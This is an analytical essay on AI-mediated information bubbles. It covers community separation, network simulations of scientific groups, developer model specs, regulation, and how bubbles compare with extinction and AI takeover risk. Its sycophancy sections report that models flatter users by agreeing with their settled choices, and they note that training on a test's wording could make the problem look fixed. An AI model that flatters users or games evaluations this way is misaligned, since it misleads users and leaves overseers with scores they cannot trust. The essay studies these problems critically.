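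The critic has since argued that some of these problems probably cannot be solved in time without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades. Defending people against AI persuasion may require understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good, and progress in comparable fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, has been slow. The critic compares a company that tries to align AI with almost no philosophers on staff to one that tries to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. Someone replied that people have worked on some of these problems for centuries, so a few more decades might not be enough either.

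The critic also describes how defences against persuasion could make a failure permanent. Suppose each person's AI uses a model of how that person thinks to block anything that might corrupt them. If the early models are poor, people will need one another's help to improve them. But an honest offer to correct someone's model would look the same as an attempt to get past it, so a filter that worked as intended would block both.

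## Could separate information environments do good?

A filter that blocks honest critics along with swindlers does harm, but it may do less than having no filter. Suppose Nadia hears ten arguments strong enough to change her mind and can't tell which are honest. If nine come from people who want to mislead her, listening will usually leave her with worse beliefs, so she would be sensible to refuse. If only two do, she should listen. Most people today are probably nearer the second case. If AI made manipulation as easy and skilful as the homeschool scenario assumes, more people would be in the first, and the pastor would have some justification for shielding his congregation.

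Courts already use separation to protect deliberation. A judge can forbid jurors to read about a case or discuss it with outsiders, and occasionally keeps them in a hotel until they reach a verdict. But jurors hear lawyers for both sides, and they go home afterwards. An AI-mediated bubble could give people the same protection from outside pressure, but it might not show them both sides or come to an end.

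### Thinking apart and meeting again

The researcher who proposed decoupling deliberation from competition considered something similar for whole groups. If Alice and Bob fear each other's powers of persuasion, they can separate, think among people they trust, and meet again when they are ready, possibly after a very long time. Separating would also remove a reason to hurry. While they keep talking, each has a motive to become cleverer faster than the other, and might hand over decisions to AI systems that neither fully trusts.

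But they can't learn from each other while they are apart, even if they continue to do business. The proposer also doubted that they could easily reconvene. Either might have turned hostile in the meantime, and the other would have trouble finding out.

Even a small suspicion could keep Alice and Bob apart. Suppose an honest conversation is worth 10 to Alice, and a conversation with a Bob who is out to manipulate her is worth minus 100. She should talk to him only if she thinks the chance that he has turned hostile is below 1 in 11. After a century of silence, she could hardly be that confident. Bob faces the same calculation, so two honest groups might never speak again. One commenter on the proposal feared a similar outcome, in which small communities with high internal trust keep thinking but can't pass on what they learn.

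The proposer suggested some remedies and admitted that they were exotic. Alice and Bob could show each other records of what happened while they were apart, or each could join a new community built for the purpose, with origins that everyone trusted. More simply, they could agree on rules against manipulation before they separated, ideally before anyone grew suspicious. The proposer still expected all of this to be messy.

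Scientists have benefited from separate information environments on a small scale. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, produced the first image of a black hole. The astronomers worried that they might talk one another into seeing what they expected. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how they split into four teams, which worked for seven weeks without discussing their images or even the quality of the data. All four teams produced a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly the size of an orange on the Moon as seen from Earth. Because the teams had not influenced one another, their agreement was good evidence that the ring was real. The ring's thickness varied substantially between the images, which gave the astronomers reason not to rely on that detail.

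The teams had the same data, the same goal, and a common way to compare their images. Communities that separate over religion or politics might have none of these advantages. Alice and Bob would at least have to agree on a date and a method of comparison before they parted.

### How hearing less can help a group learn

Philosophers who simulate scientific communities have an argument for separation that applies even when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. The researchers are 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent confident that the new treatment is better. Each uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one. Doctors already know how well the old treatment works, so using it provides no evidence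 about whether the new one is better.

Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both researchers who try it have bad luck. Each gets a result that is one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse. If all four hear both results, their confidence that the treatment is better falls to 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. Nobody thinks it is better any more, so nobody tries it again, and they never discover their mistake. The chance of this much bad luck is 16 per cent. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56 per cent sure, so she would have carried on and might have discovered that the treatment was better.

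Zollman then simulated larger groups in three kinds of network. In a ring, each researcher hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with one member linked to everybody, and in a complete network everyone hears from everyone. Each researcher starts with a random belief. In every round, researchers use the treatment they prefer, see their own results and their neighbours', and update by Bayes' rule. A run ends when everyone has abandoned the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is better. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring settled on the better treatment most often but took the longest. The complete network was the fastest and the least reliable, and the wheel was between the two in both speed and reliability.

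He also tested every possible network of up to six people, and those with fewer links tended to be more reliable. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results discourages only a few researchers, so somebody usually keeps testing the new treatment long enough to show its worth. When results were disappointing, about four times as many people switched treatments in a six-person network where everyone was linked as in the most reliable one.

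Something like this may have happened in medicine. In 1954 a study convinced most researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so for decades they blamed ulcers on acid. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was a major cause. Researchers who had never heard of the 1954 study might have kept looking for bacteria in the stomach.

### How often the effect appears

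*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran these simulations under a much wider range of conditions and found that the benefit was usually small or absent. In Zollman's runs, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank as researchers treated more patients per round or the group grew. With 100 researchers, the ring found the better treatment in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

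So sparse networks help only when good evidence is scarce, and they help by keeping some of that evidence from people who need it. Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better ways to stop a group from agreeing too soon, which would still let everyone see all the results. Some researchers could keep testing the unpopular option out of stubbornness or curiosity, or the group could require more data before it settles. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise treat cutting links as only one of several ways to make a group more accurate, and warn that such gains often take a lot of resources.

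It is doubtful whether the models apply to the beliefs that matter most for the far future, even though sparse networks might seem most helpful for questions about how to live, where evidence is scarce and slow to arrive. The simulated researchers can at least see whether a patient recovers, but a community has no comparable way to learn that its religion is false or its values are poor.

Research on people gives the idea some support. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews experiments in which limiting what participants learned from one another sometimes improved a group's performance, because its members tried more varied solutions. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) reports that dense networks do best on easy problems and sparser ones on hard problems, and that networks that gradually grow denser can beat any fixed one. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with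 Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer that groups who communicate intermittently can outperform those in constant contact. These findings favour separating groups for a while and then pooling what each has learned. But more contact can also be better. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), a study of AI agent groups, fully connected and hierarchical groups improved the most, while sparse groups and rings improved more gradually.

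### Why a sealed bubble is different

Even in the ring, a discovery can eventually reach everyone. Zollman recommends limiting information only if this does not break the network into separate pieces. In his model, a researcher with no links who starts out doubting the new treatment will never try it or hear from anyone who has. Since initial beliefs are random, about half of these researchers would stay wrong forever.

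One advantage of sealed communities is that they needn't all fail together. Suppose a single connected world has an 80 per cent chance of settling on the right answer to some question. Ten sealed communities, each with the same independent chance, would almost certainly include at least one that got it right (1 − 0.2¹⁰). But on average two of the ten would be wrong, and they would stay wrong if no information passed between communities. The expected share of people with the right answer is 80 per cent in both cases. Separation raises that share only if the communities later compare answers and the mistaken ones can recognise a better answer. It also has to produce a variety of answers, which it might not do if every community relied on AI models that give similar ones.

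Whom people share evidence with matters as much as how much they share. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 70,000 groups of 100 honest and perfectly rational people, each of whom began with one piece of evidence. When people exchanged a lot of evidence and met at random, they converged on the truth. When they exchanged a lot but mostly met people who already agreed with them, they split into opposing camps, and the average belief was furthest from the truth. Groups that exchanged little did moderately well under either meeting pattern. An AI-mediated bubble looks more like the second case, the worst of these, than like Zollman's ring, because its occupant gets plenty of information but nearly all of it fits what she already thinks. Even so, sharing usually left the simulated people better informed than they were at the start.

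Exchanging some information may not be enough to bring separate communities to agree. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) describes a simulation in which 16 scientists chose between two theories of burning, the oxygen theory and the older phlogiston theory. Eight could see only how much gas a burning substance took up, which both theories predicted equally well. The other eight could see only whether the substance grew heavier, which only the oxygen theory predicted correctly. When the two groups told each other only what they expected to observe under each theory, they went on favouring different theories. When they also shared how strongly they had come to support each theory, both groups favoured the oxygen theory. An assistant that relayed outside news but left out why outsiders had changed their minds could keep its user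 in disagreement with them indefinitely.

Isolation may also be a poor defence against propaganda. Rosenstock and colleagues cite simulations of scientific communities where some members only want to push their own view, and better-connected networks did better. Presumably, more honest data makes it easier to outweigh a propagandist's data. The simulations don't refute the case for filtering, since Nadia faces skilled manipulators rather than biased reports, but they suggest that more contact with honest people might protect her better than less contact with everyone.

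Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) suggest a compromise in which groups are semi-isolated, which preserves variety but still lets good solutions spread. A monastery with a library and visitors might be an example. In several other kinds of model that Zollman reviews, groups become polarised when their members trust one another but distrust outsiders. Such groups are close to Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber. To avoid polarisation, a semi-isolated group would need to keep some trust in outsiders as well as some contact with them.

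### The liberty to live apart

People may also have a right to live apart, whether or not anyone learns from it. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave some arguments for such freedom that depend on this learning and others that don't. He thought that because people are fallible, they should try different "experiments of living" to show which ways of life work. The Amish, for instance, bear the burden of finding out what life without smartphones is like, and anyone can look at the result. The argument from learning gives little support to a sealed bubble, because outsiders can't learn from an experiment they never see, and those inside can't compare it with anything else.

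But Mill would not have forced such communities to open up. He strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy, yet he thought outsiders should leave the Mormons alone as long as they attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members go.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single society could suit everyone, so the best arrangement would be a framework in which people could found, join and leave communities of many kinds. A community could impose rules on its members that a state should not, because they had chosen it and could go elsewhere. Communities that nobody liked would lose their members. This freedom to leave might supply some of the discipline that decoupling would otherwise remove, but only if people hear about the alternatives, which an AI filter could hide from them.

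A community may also want to preserve something its neighbours would not miss, such as its language. If the children of a small language group spend their days in the majority's media, the language may die within a few generations, even if nobody intends to destroy it. An AI that wrote good novels and films in that language could help keep it alive. This kind of separation would make the world more varied, and children who grew up with those novels could still read the majority's newspapers.

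A legal right to leave does little for members unless they know what else exists, have the skills to earn a living there (which Haredi boys' schools often don't teach), and can afford the move. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that members whom a Hutterite colony had expelled for joining another church had no claim to a share of its property. A public income would help people afford to leave, but it would do less for somebody like Maya, who might have to give up her closest companion if the company that runs Lira didn't let users take their companions with them.

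### Children who never chose

All these arguments work best for adults. Nozick admitted that children were a harder problem for his framework. He thought someone must make sure they learn about the range of alternatives, but recognised that their home community might especially want to keep some of those alternatives from them.

The best-known legal case on this is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and fined three Amish fathers five dollars each for keeping theirs at home after the eighth grade. The US Supreme Court sided with the fathers, reasoning that another year or two of school would do little for children who were going to live on Amish farms, but could seriously endanger the community's way of life. It also thought that those who later left the community would have enough practical skill to support themselves. Justice William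 Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that only one of the children had testified about her own wishes. A child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, he wrote, and the parents' decision could permanently prevent that.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this objection in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). A small child cannot yet exercise some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, but adults can violate them in advance by making sure the child never can. Feinberg thought that parents and the state should hold these rights in trust until the child grows up.

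Taken literally, this asks too much, because every upbringing closes off some futures. A child who practises the violin for six hours a day will probably never be an Olympic swimmer, and one who grows up without any tradition misses what it is like to belong to one from birth. A more reasonable standard is that children reach adulthood able to understand and consider lives other than their parents'. The Amish children in *Yoder* arguably met it, since they had spent eight years in public schools and lived among non-Amish neighbours. The case concerned only the last year or two of their education. An AI that taught, entertained and befriended a child from birth, and screened everyone else who spoke to her, would control far more of her childhood than the fathers in *Yoder* asked to control.

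### Telling good separation from bad

These arguments suggest three questions about any separate information environment: whether its members can leave, whether members and outsiders still learn of each other's results, and whether people could reverse the separation if it proved to be a mistake.

| Who is separate | Can they leave? | Do results travel? | Could the separation be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
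| The black hole teams | Yes | After seven weeks | Yes, by design |
| The Amish | Yes, but they see less of their families | Partly, since they use modern medicine but refuse mass media | Yes, and they have relaxed some rules already |
| Maya | Yes, but nothing prompts her to | Hardly at all | Yes, while there are still people she can talk to |
| The homeschool group in the year 3000 | Only if they learn what else exists | Only what the filters let through | Less and less, if the founders never die and the filters keep improving |

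The freedom to leave a separate community mainly protects the people inside it, children most of all. If the community and outsiders share their results, they can learn from each other, which is what makes Mill's experiments and Zollman's sparse networks useful. Reversibility matters most for the far future, because people can eventually correct even a badly run separation if they can still end it.

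A community can do well on one count and badly on another. A monastery might let anyone leave but ignore all outside scholarship, and a research laboratory might publish everything while binding its staff to stay for decades. The answers also change over time. A congregation might adopt a filter, planning to use it for a year while its members think, but by the time somebody proposes switching it off, the congregation may have children who have never known anything else.

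Distance could eventually make a separation permanent without anyone choosing it. Another commenter on the decoupling proposal pointed out that if groups race to claim other parts of the universe before they have finished talking, some of their ships will travel so far apart that they can never communicate again. The proposer expected people to reach agreements before that happened.

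## What could keep people reachable, and at what cost to their freedom?

A bubble stays reversible only if something from outside keeps reaching the person in it. The simplest way to arrange this is through the assistant, because the company that makes it can train it to mention what its user is missing. But Maya asked for a podcast about things she likes, and an assistant that kept steering her to other subjects would be deciding for her what she ought to hear.

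### What developers want their models to do

Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. One section covers epistemic autonomy, people's ability to think and judge for themselves. As a rule of thumb for spotting manipulation, Claude should be suspicious of its own attempts to influence someone if it would not feel comfortable disclosing them or if the person would be upset to find out. Anthropic accepts that people will depend on AI for information, as they depend on doctors and encyclopedias, provided their trust responds to how reliable the AI is. On political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and avoid volunteering opinions.

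A flattering bubble could pass the manipulation test, since someone who asked for agreement would not be upset to learn that she was getting it. It would probably fail the trust test, because a person who hears from only one assistant can't easily tell when it has become unreliable. Neither test is absolute. Anthropic reserves its hard constraints for acts like helping with a biological attack, and leaves Claude to weigh epistemic autonomy against ordinary helpfulness. Businesses that build products on Claude can also change the political defaults, so a church could probably give its members a version that mainly defended the church's positions.

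OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear, but may take a side when asked.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to bubbles. In it, OpenAI says that a model serves its user badly if it aims only for immediate approval, but undermines her agency if it privately decides what she "really" wants. OpenAI therefore wants its model, GPT, to raise considerations and help the user reflect, without treating a guess about her eventual decision as the decision. If she is about to send an angry email, GPT can suggest that she might regret it. Similarly,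 GPT could presumably warn the pastor in the homeschool scenario that his filter might leave the congregation's children unable to judge their faith for themselves, and then help him build it anyway.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for stopping there. The company says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, so it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good. If they did, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses its products.

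### Do the models comply?

OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. It tested them against an earlier version using 596 short conversations, each written to check one clause (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

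Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts were simple and everyday, and one of OpenAI's own models did the grading. A short test conversation also differs greatly from a year of daily talk with someone who has told the assistant everything about herself.

Outside tests give more mixed results. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions in which either choice was defensible, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. When asked neutrally whether Luna was the better choice, the models agreed 48 per cent of the time. When the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", they agreed 41 per cent of the time. The drop was largest among newer models, at 32 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

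When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models, so the lower agreement with "right?" may not be progress against sycophancy. The model GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often with "right?" and 48 points more often with a settled choice. Parikh suggests that if developers trained their models on "right?" questions, a test using the same phrase would show that the problem was fixed even if the models still gave in to other wordings. Agreeing about a cat's name is harmless, and one-word answers are unlike real advice, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust any single sycophancy score.

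### Less flattery, and its side effects

Some models already flatter their users very rarely, but removing flattery from an existing model can make it harder to correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted a tiny set of weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that supported sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell significantly and most other abilities survived, but the models also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. A model seems to use some of the same weights to give in to its user as to learn from her.

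*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) cites several studies in which reducing models' agreement with false beliefs did not necessarily restore correct answers, and models sometimes became uncertain instead. An uncertain model would tell someone who wrongly believes a food additive is harmful that the matter is unclear. That is better than telling her she is right, but it won't change her mind.

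Users may get less sycophantic answers by asking questions instead of stating their views. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic towards statements than questions, especially statements in the first person. "Is this additive harmful?" should therefore get a straighter answer than "I think this additive is harmful." Asking this way doesn't restrict users' freedom or give anyone else power, but it depends on the user wanting a straight answer.

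### The customer can leave

Since people often prefer a flattering chatbot, a developer that removes the flattery may lose some customers. Suppose a popular assistant wrongly agrees with its users 20 per cent of the time, and its developer cuts this to 5 per cent. A tenth of the users dislike the change and move to a rival that wrongly agrees 50 per cent of the time. The overall rate falls to 9.5 per cent (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50), but the rate for those who left rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If more than a third had left, the overall rate would have risen too.

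Even if every large company agreed to the same standards, people could use open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain and run without the developer's permission. Nobody can recall the copies. Parikh also tested four open training pipelines, whose developers publish the model at successive stages of training. None of the models resisted "right?" at any stage, and in all four pipelines the later training made them more likely to agree with a settled choice. A congregation that wanted a loyal assistant could start from one of these models and add its own doctrine, and the model wouldn't have to be very capable to flatter its users.

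Developers' policies are therefore likely to help Maya more than the pastor. She drifted into her bubble, and she probably wouldn't switch assistants if hers occasionally asked whether she had spoken to her colleague about that documentary. The pastor would switch, because he knows what he wants.

### Tools that show people more

Another approach leaves the assistant unchanged and gives people better ways to check what it tells them. Forethought imagines software that traces a claim to its origin, highlights persuasive but misleading language, shows anyone's record of accuracy and attaches other people's corrections to everything a person reads online. It reports no measurements of these tools' effects, but a simpler version of the correction tool exists.

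On the social network X, users can write corrections called Community Notes, which other users rate. To keep the larger political side from deciding which notes appear, the published algorithm models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ. Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generously the user rates, and fᵤfₙ is how well the note's slant matches the user's. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal once slant is accounted for, and a note appears only if this is high enough. Suppose 900 raters lean left and 100 lean right. A note that pleases 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right gets 82 per cent approval overall, and one that pleases 70 per cent of each side gets 70 per cent. A simple vote would favour the first note, but the algorithm is designed to favour the second.

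*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that reposts of a misleading post fell by about 46 per cent once a note appeared. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most of the spread came before the note. Changing how feeds rank posts can slightly reduce hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025), a browser extension moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X for ten days, and participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

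This is one of the less dangerous remedies because no company or official decides which notes are true. But it would work badly in an AI-mediated bubble. A note needs a post that many people can see and raters who usually disagree. Nobody else will read the article that Maya's system wrote for her this morning, so nobody else can correct it. To correct it, a tool would have to check its claims against sources she shares with other people, and her assistant would have to allow this.

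AI can do such checking cheaply, but people may not use the results well. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna et al., 2024) reports that a language model correctly identified most false headlines, but its verdicts did not make participants better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, participants believed the headline less. Today's models are more accurate, which should reduce that harm. The long conversations that weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories worked much better than these verdicts, perhaps because they addressed each person's reasons.

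One commenter on Forethought's essay thought checking claims was easier than getting people to want accurate beliefs, since AI can supply huge amounts of clerical labour for tracing claims. People who feel threatened tend to seek safety in a group, and then use what they say, and even what they believe, to show loyalty to it. If that is right, the homeschooling parents would be more likely to install a fact-checker if the outside world were less frightening. Stopping swindlers might then do more to bring people out of their bubbles than any tool aimed at the bubbles.

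### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. The rule has applied to the first of these companies since August 2023. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easy to find on Facebook and Instagram and to keep it on once a user selects it.

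The rule gives users a choice without making anyone a judge of truth, but it may not make many people more open to other views. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources, and their polarisation did not measurably change. Chatbots also differ from feeds, because a chatbot with no profile of its user can still agree with whatever she has just told it.

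American states have started to regulate companion chatbots such as Maya's Lira. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. For users the operator knows are minors, California's law, in effect since January 2026, also requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and measures against sexual content. From July 2027, operators must report to California on how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. Both laws address self-harm and the risk of mistaking a chatbot for a human, but neither requires a chatbot to mention other people's opinions.

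A law that did require this would probably meet a constitutional objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech. A company could argue the same about an assistant's answers. Users could object too, since adults are free to read only one newspaper.

The case for intervention is stronger for children, but most protections are based on the assumption that companies are the danger and parents are the remedy. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. This may well benefit children with good teachers and friends, but it removes one of the few places where a child whose parents control her only other source of information might have met a stranger's view. Parental controls have the same weakness, because in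 the homeschool scenario the parents set up the filter.

### Limits on permanent promises

If nobody can reliably draw people out of a bubble, governments might at least stop them from making it permanent. One researcher, who proposed decoupling deliberation from competition, would restrict some binding commitments and accepts that this is paternalistic. The restrictions might cover editing minds or permanently instructing AIs to enforce a creed. The researcher thinks dictatorship, the usual context for discussing such commitments, accounts for only a small part of the risk. Citizens of a democracy could also bind themselves to views they had not thought through.

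Forbidding people to edit their own minds would restrict believers' freedom less than it may seem. A monk could still choose every day to stay in the monastery, and would lose only the power to stop himself from choosing differently in 30 years. Mill wanted wide liberty for unusual ways of life, but he denied that people should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to end it.

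In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. The limit could also be an amount of computation, which makes sense if AI systems can fit centuries of thought into a calendar year. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Starting with interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

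He also proposes delaying the settlement of space, because it could separate groups permanently. For instance, a new treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He says nobody has examined any of these ideas in depth, and he expects many to prove misguided.

An expiry date on a filter does little if the people who vote on renewal never hear the case against it. Suppose a congregation must renew its filter every 20 years. If each vote has a 95 per cent chance of passing, the filter has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving the 50 votes in a thousand years (0.95⁵⁰). If members' assistants raise each vote's chance of passing to 99.9 per cent, the filter's chance of surviving rises to about 95 per cent. Expiry clauses therefore work best if people adopt them before they lose contact with outside views, and combine them with something that maintains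 that contact.

Another problem with a ban on permanent commitments is that it would itself require a lasting one. To hold for centuries, the ban would need a very powerful enforcer that could find and stop anyone training an AI to guard a creed, including on private computers with open-weight models.

### Who decides what counts as open?

Governments already try to influence the values that AI models express. Lawfare describes a year of US executive orders, procurement rules and federal agency interventions aimed at these values, and many states have considered or passed their own laws. An order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, so officials must decide which models qualify. A rule that assistants must present "credible opposing views" would give officials similar discretion over what everybody hears. If the office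 enforcing it had a 5 per cent chance each decade of passing to someone who used it to spread their own beliefs, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A regulator captured in this way could mislead a whole country in the same direction, rather than just the people inside one private bubble.

Leaving the matter to companies doesn't remove the problem. A second Lawfare article argues that Anthropic overstates the legitimacy of its constitution and plays down who really holds the power to shape Claude's behaviour. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but the company writes the constitution and trains Claude on it. Publishing the constitution helps somewhat, because outsiders can tell which behaviour the company intended and complain about the rest. Competition helps too, because users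 can leave a company whose model preaches at them. But the freedom that protects them from a bad censor also lets them just as easily leave an honest model for a more flattering one.

Remedies that give nobody power over what people believe, such as a feed without profiling, are mostly too weak to reach someone who doesn't want to be reached. For adults, that weakness may be worth accepting. For children, a narrow duty might be enough, requiring that each child regularly spend time, unsupervised, with people their parents did not choose. The Amish children in *Yoder* had eight years of this at public school. Officials would not have to rule on questions of fact, such as the age of the Earth, but they would still have to decide who those people could be.

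## How should this harm be weighed against extinction, AI takeover and concentration of power?

Remedies for bubbles restrict freedom and use money and attention that could go towards preventing extinction, an AI takeover or a dictatorship. One way to compare bubbles with these dangers is to write the expected value of the future as V = S × F. S is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe that destroys nearly all of the future's value. F is the share of the best achievable value that people would realise, on average, if they avoided such a catastrophe. If S is 50 per cent and F is 15 per cent, V is 7.5 per cent of the best achievable value.

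Extinction lowers S, as would an AI takeover if the AI systems pursue goals of little value, or a dictatorship that ruins the future. Bubbles could lower F by leading the survivors to use the future badly, which would be a trajectory change. They could also be a risk factor, lowering S by making one of these catastrophes more likely. Each loss should be counted only once. If badly informed voters let such a dictator seize power, the loss belongs in S, and counting it again in F would exaggerate the harm.

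### How much room there is to improve

MacAskill uses this formula in *Better Futures*, where he calls the two factors surviving (S) and flourishing (F). His example sets S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, figures close to his own views. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then gain 2 per cent of the best achievable value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90 per cent), or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

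Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is less confident that humanity will get through. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35 per cent. He gives about 50 per cent to something going catastrophically wrong as AI develops, including takeover and power grabs by people who do terrible things with the world. If none of that happened, and countries about as democratic as France controlled most of the resources in space, he would expect the future to achieve 10 to 20 per cent of its potential. He thinks much of the rest would be lost because people wouldn't try very hard to work out what to do with those resources.

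The table shows how much V could rise under different assumptions. The middle row is close to Greenblatt's estimates, but it applies his range of 10 to 20 per cent to every future without a catastrophe, and he gave that range only for a broadly democratic world.

| S | F | Gain in V from removing all catastrophe risk | Gain in V from raising F to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
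| 50% | 15% | 7.5 points | 42.5 points |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points |

Greenblatt gives an extreme example of what follows from such numbers. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 5 per cent and a future without takeover would achieve 10 per cent of its potential, so V is 9.5 per cent. An intervention that raised the 10 per cent to 50, but also raised the chance of takeover to 80 per cent, would bring V to 10 per cent, which is slightly better. Greenblatt is very uneasy about anyone making such a trade. For smaller, practical choices, he thinks it very plausible that making futures without a takeover 5 per cent better would beat cutting takeover risk by 0.1 per cent. With an S of 50 per cent and an F of 15 per cent, the improvement would raise V by 5 per cent. The cut, if it means a tenth of a percentage point, would raise V by 0.2 per cent.

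This makes F look extremely important, but F covers everything that could go wrong after humanity survives, and bubbles are only one of those things. Greenblatt's 10 to 20 per cent already allows for a good deal of ordinary thoughtlessness, but he assumes that people "remain basically sane". If mass withdrawal made people much less reasonable than they are now, it would cause a further loss that his estimate doesn't include.

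### What widespread bubbles would subtract

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) gives a way to break such a loss into parts. Significance is the average value a feature of the world adds or removes per unit of time, and persistence is how long the feature lasts. Their product is the feature's total value. Contingency is the share of that total that depends on a particular decision or event.

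Suppose widespread bubbles would do one unit of harm a year for 100 years. One company's assistant sets off the withdrawal, but a rival's would have done so ten years later, and the bubbles would have ended at the same time either way. The total harm is 100 units, but only 10 depend on the first company, so the contingency is 10 per cent. A regulator who delayed the withdrawal by ten years, without changing when it ended, would likewise have prevented only a tenth of the harm.

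Suppose S is 50 per cent and F would be 15 per cent without mass withdrawal, which roughly follows Greenblatt. The other numbers in this example are illustrative. There is a 30 per cent chance of mass withdrawal. If it happens, it affects people who hold 20 per cent of all influence over the future, and half the value they would have created with that influence is lost. There is a 20 per cent chance that this effect lasts about as long as civilisation does, and otherwise it disappears completely. F then falls by 0.6 per cent of its value (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2), and V falls by the same proportion, from 7.5 to 7.455 per cent.

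The table keeps the 30 per cent chance of withdrawal and the loss of half the value, and varies the other two numbers.

| Influence affected | Chance that the effect persists | Fall in V |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 3% |
| 60% | 100% | 9% |

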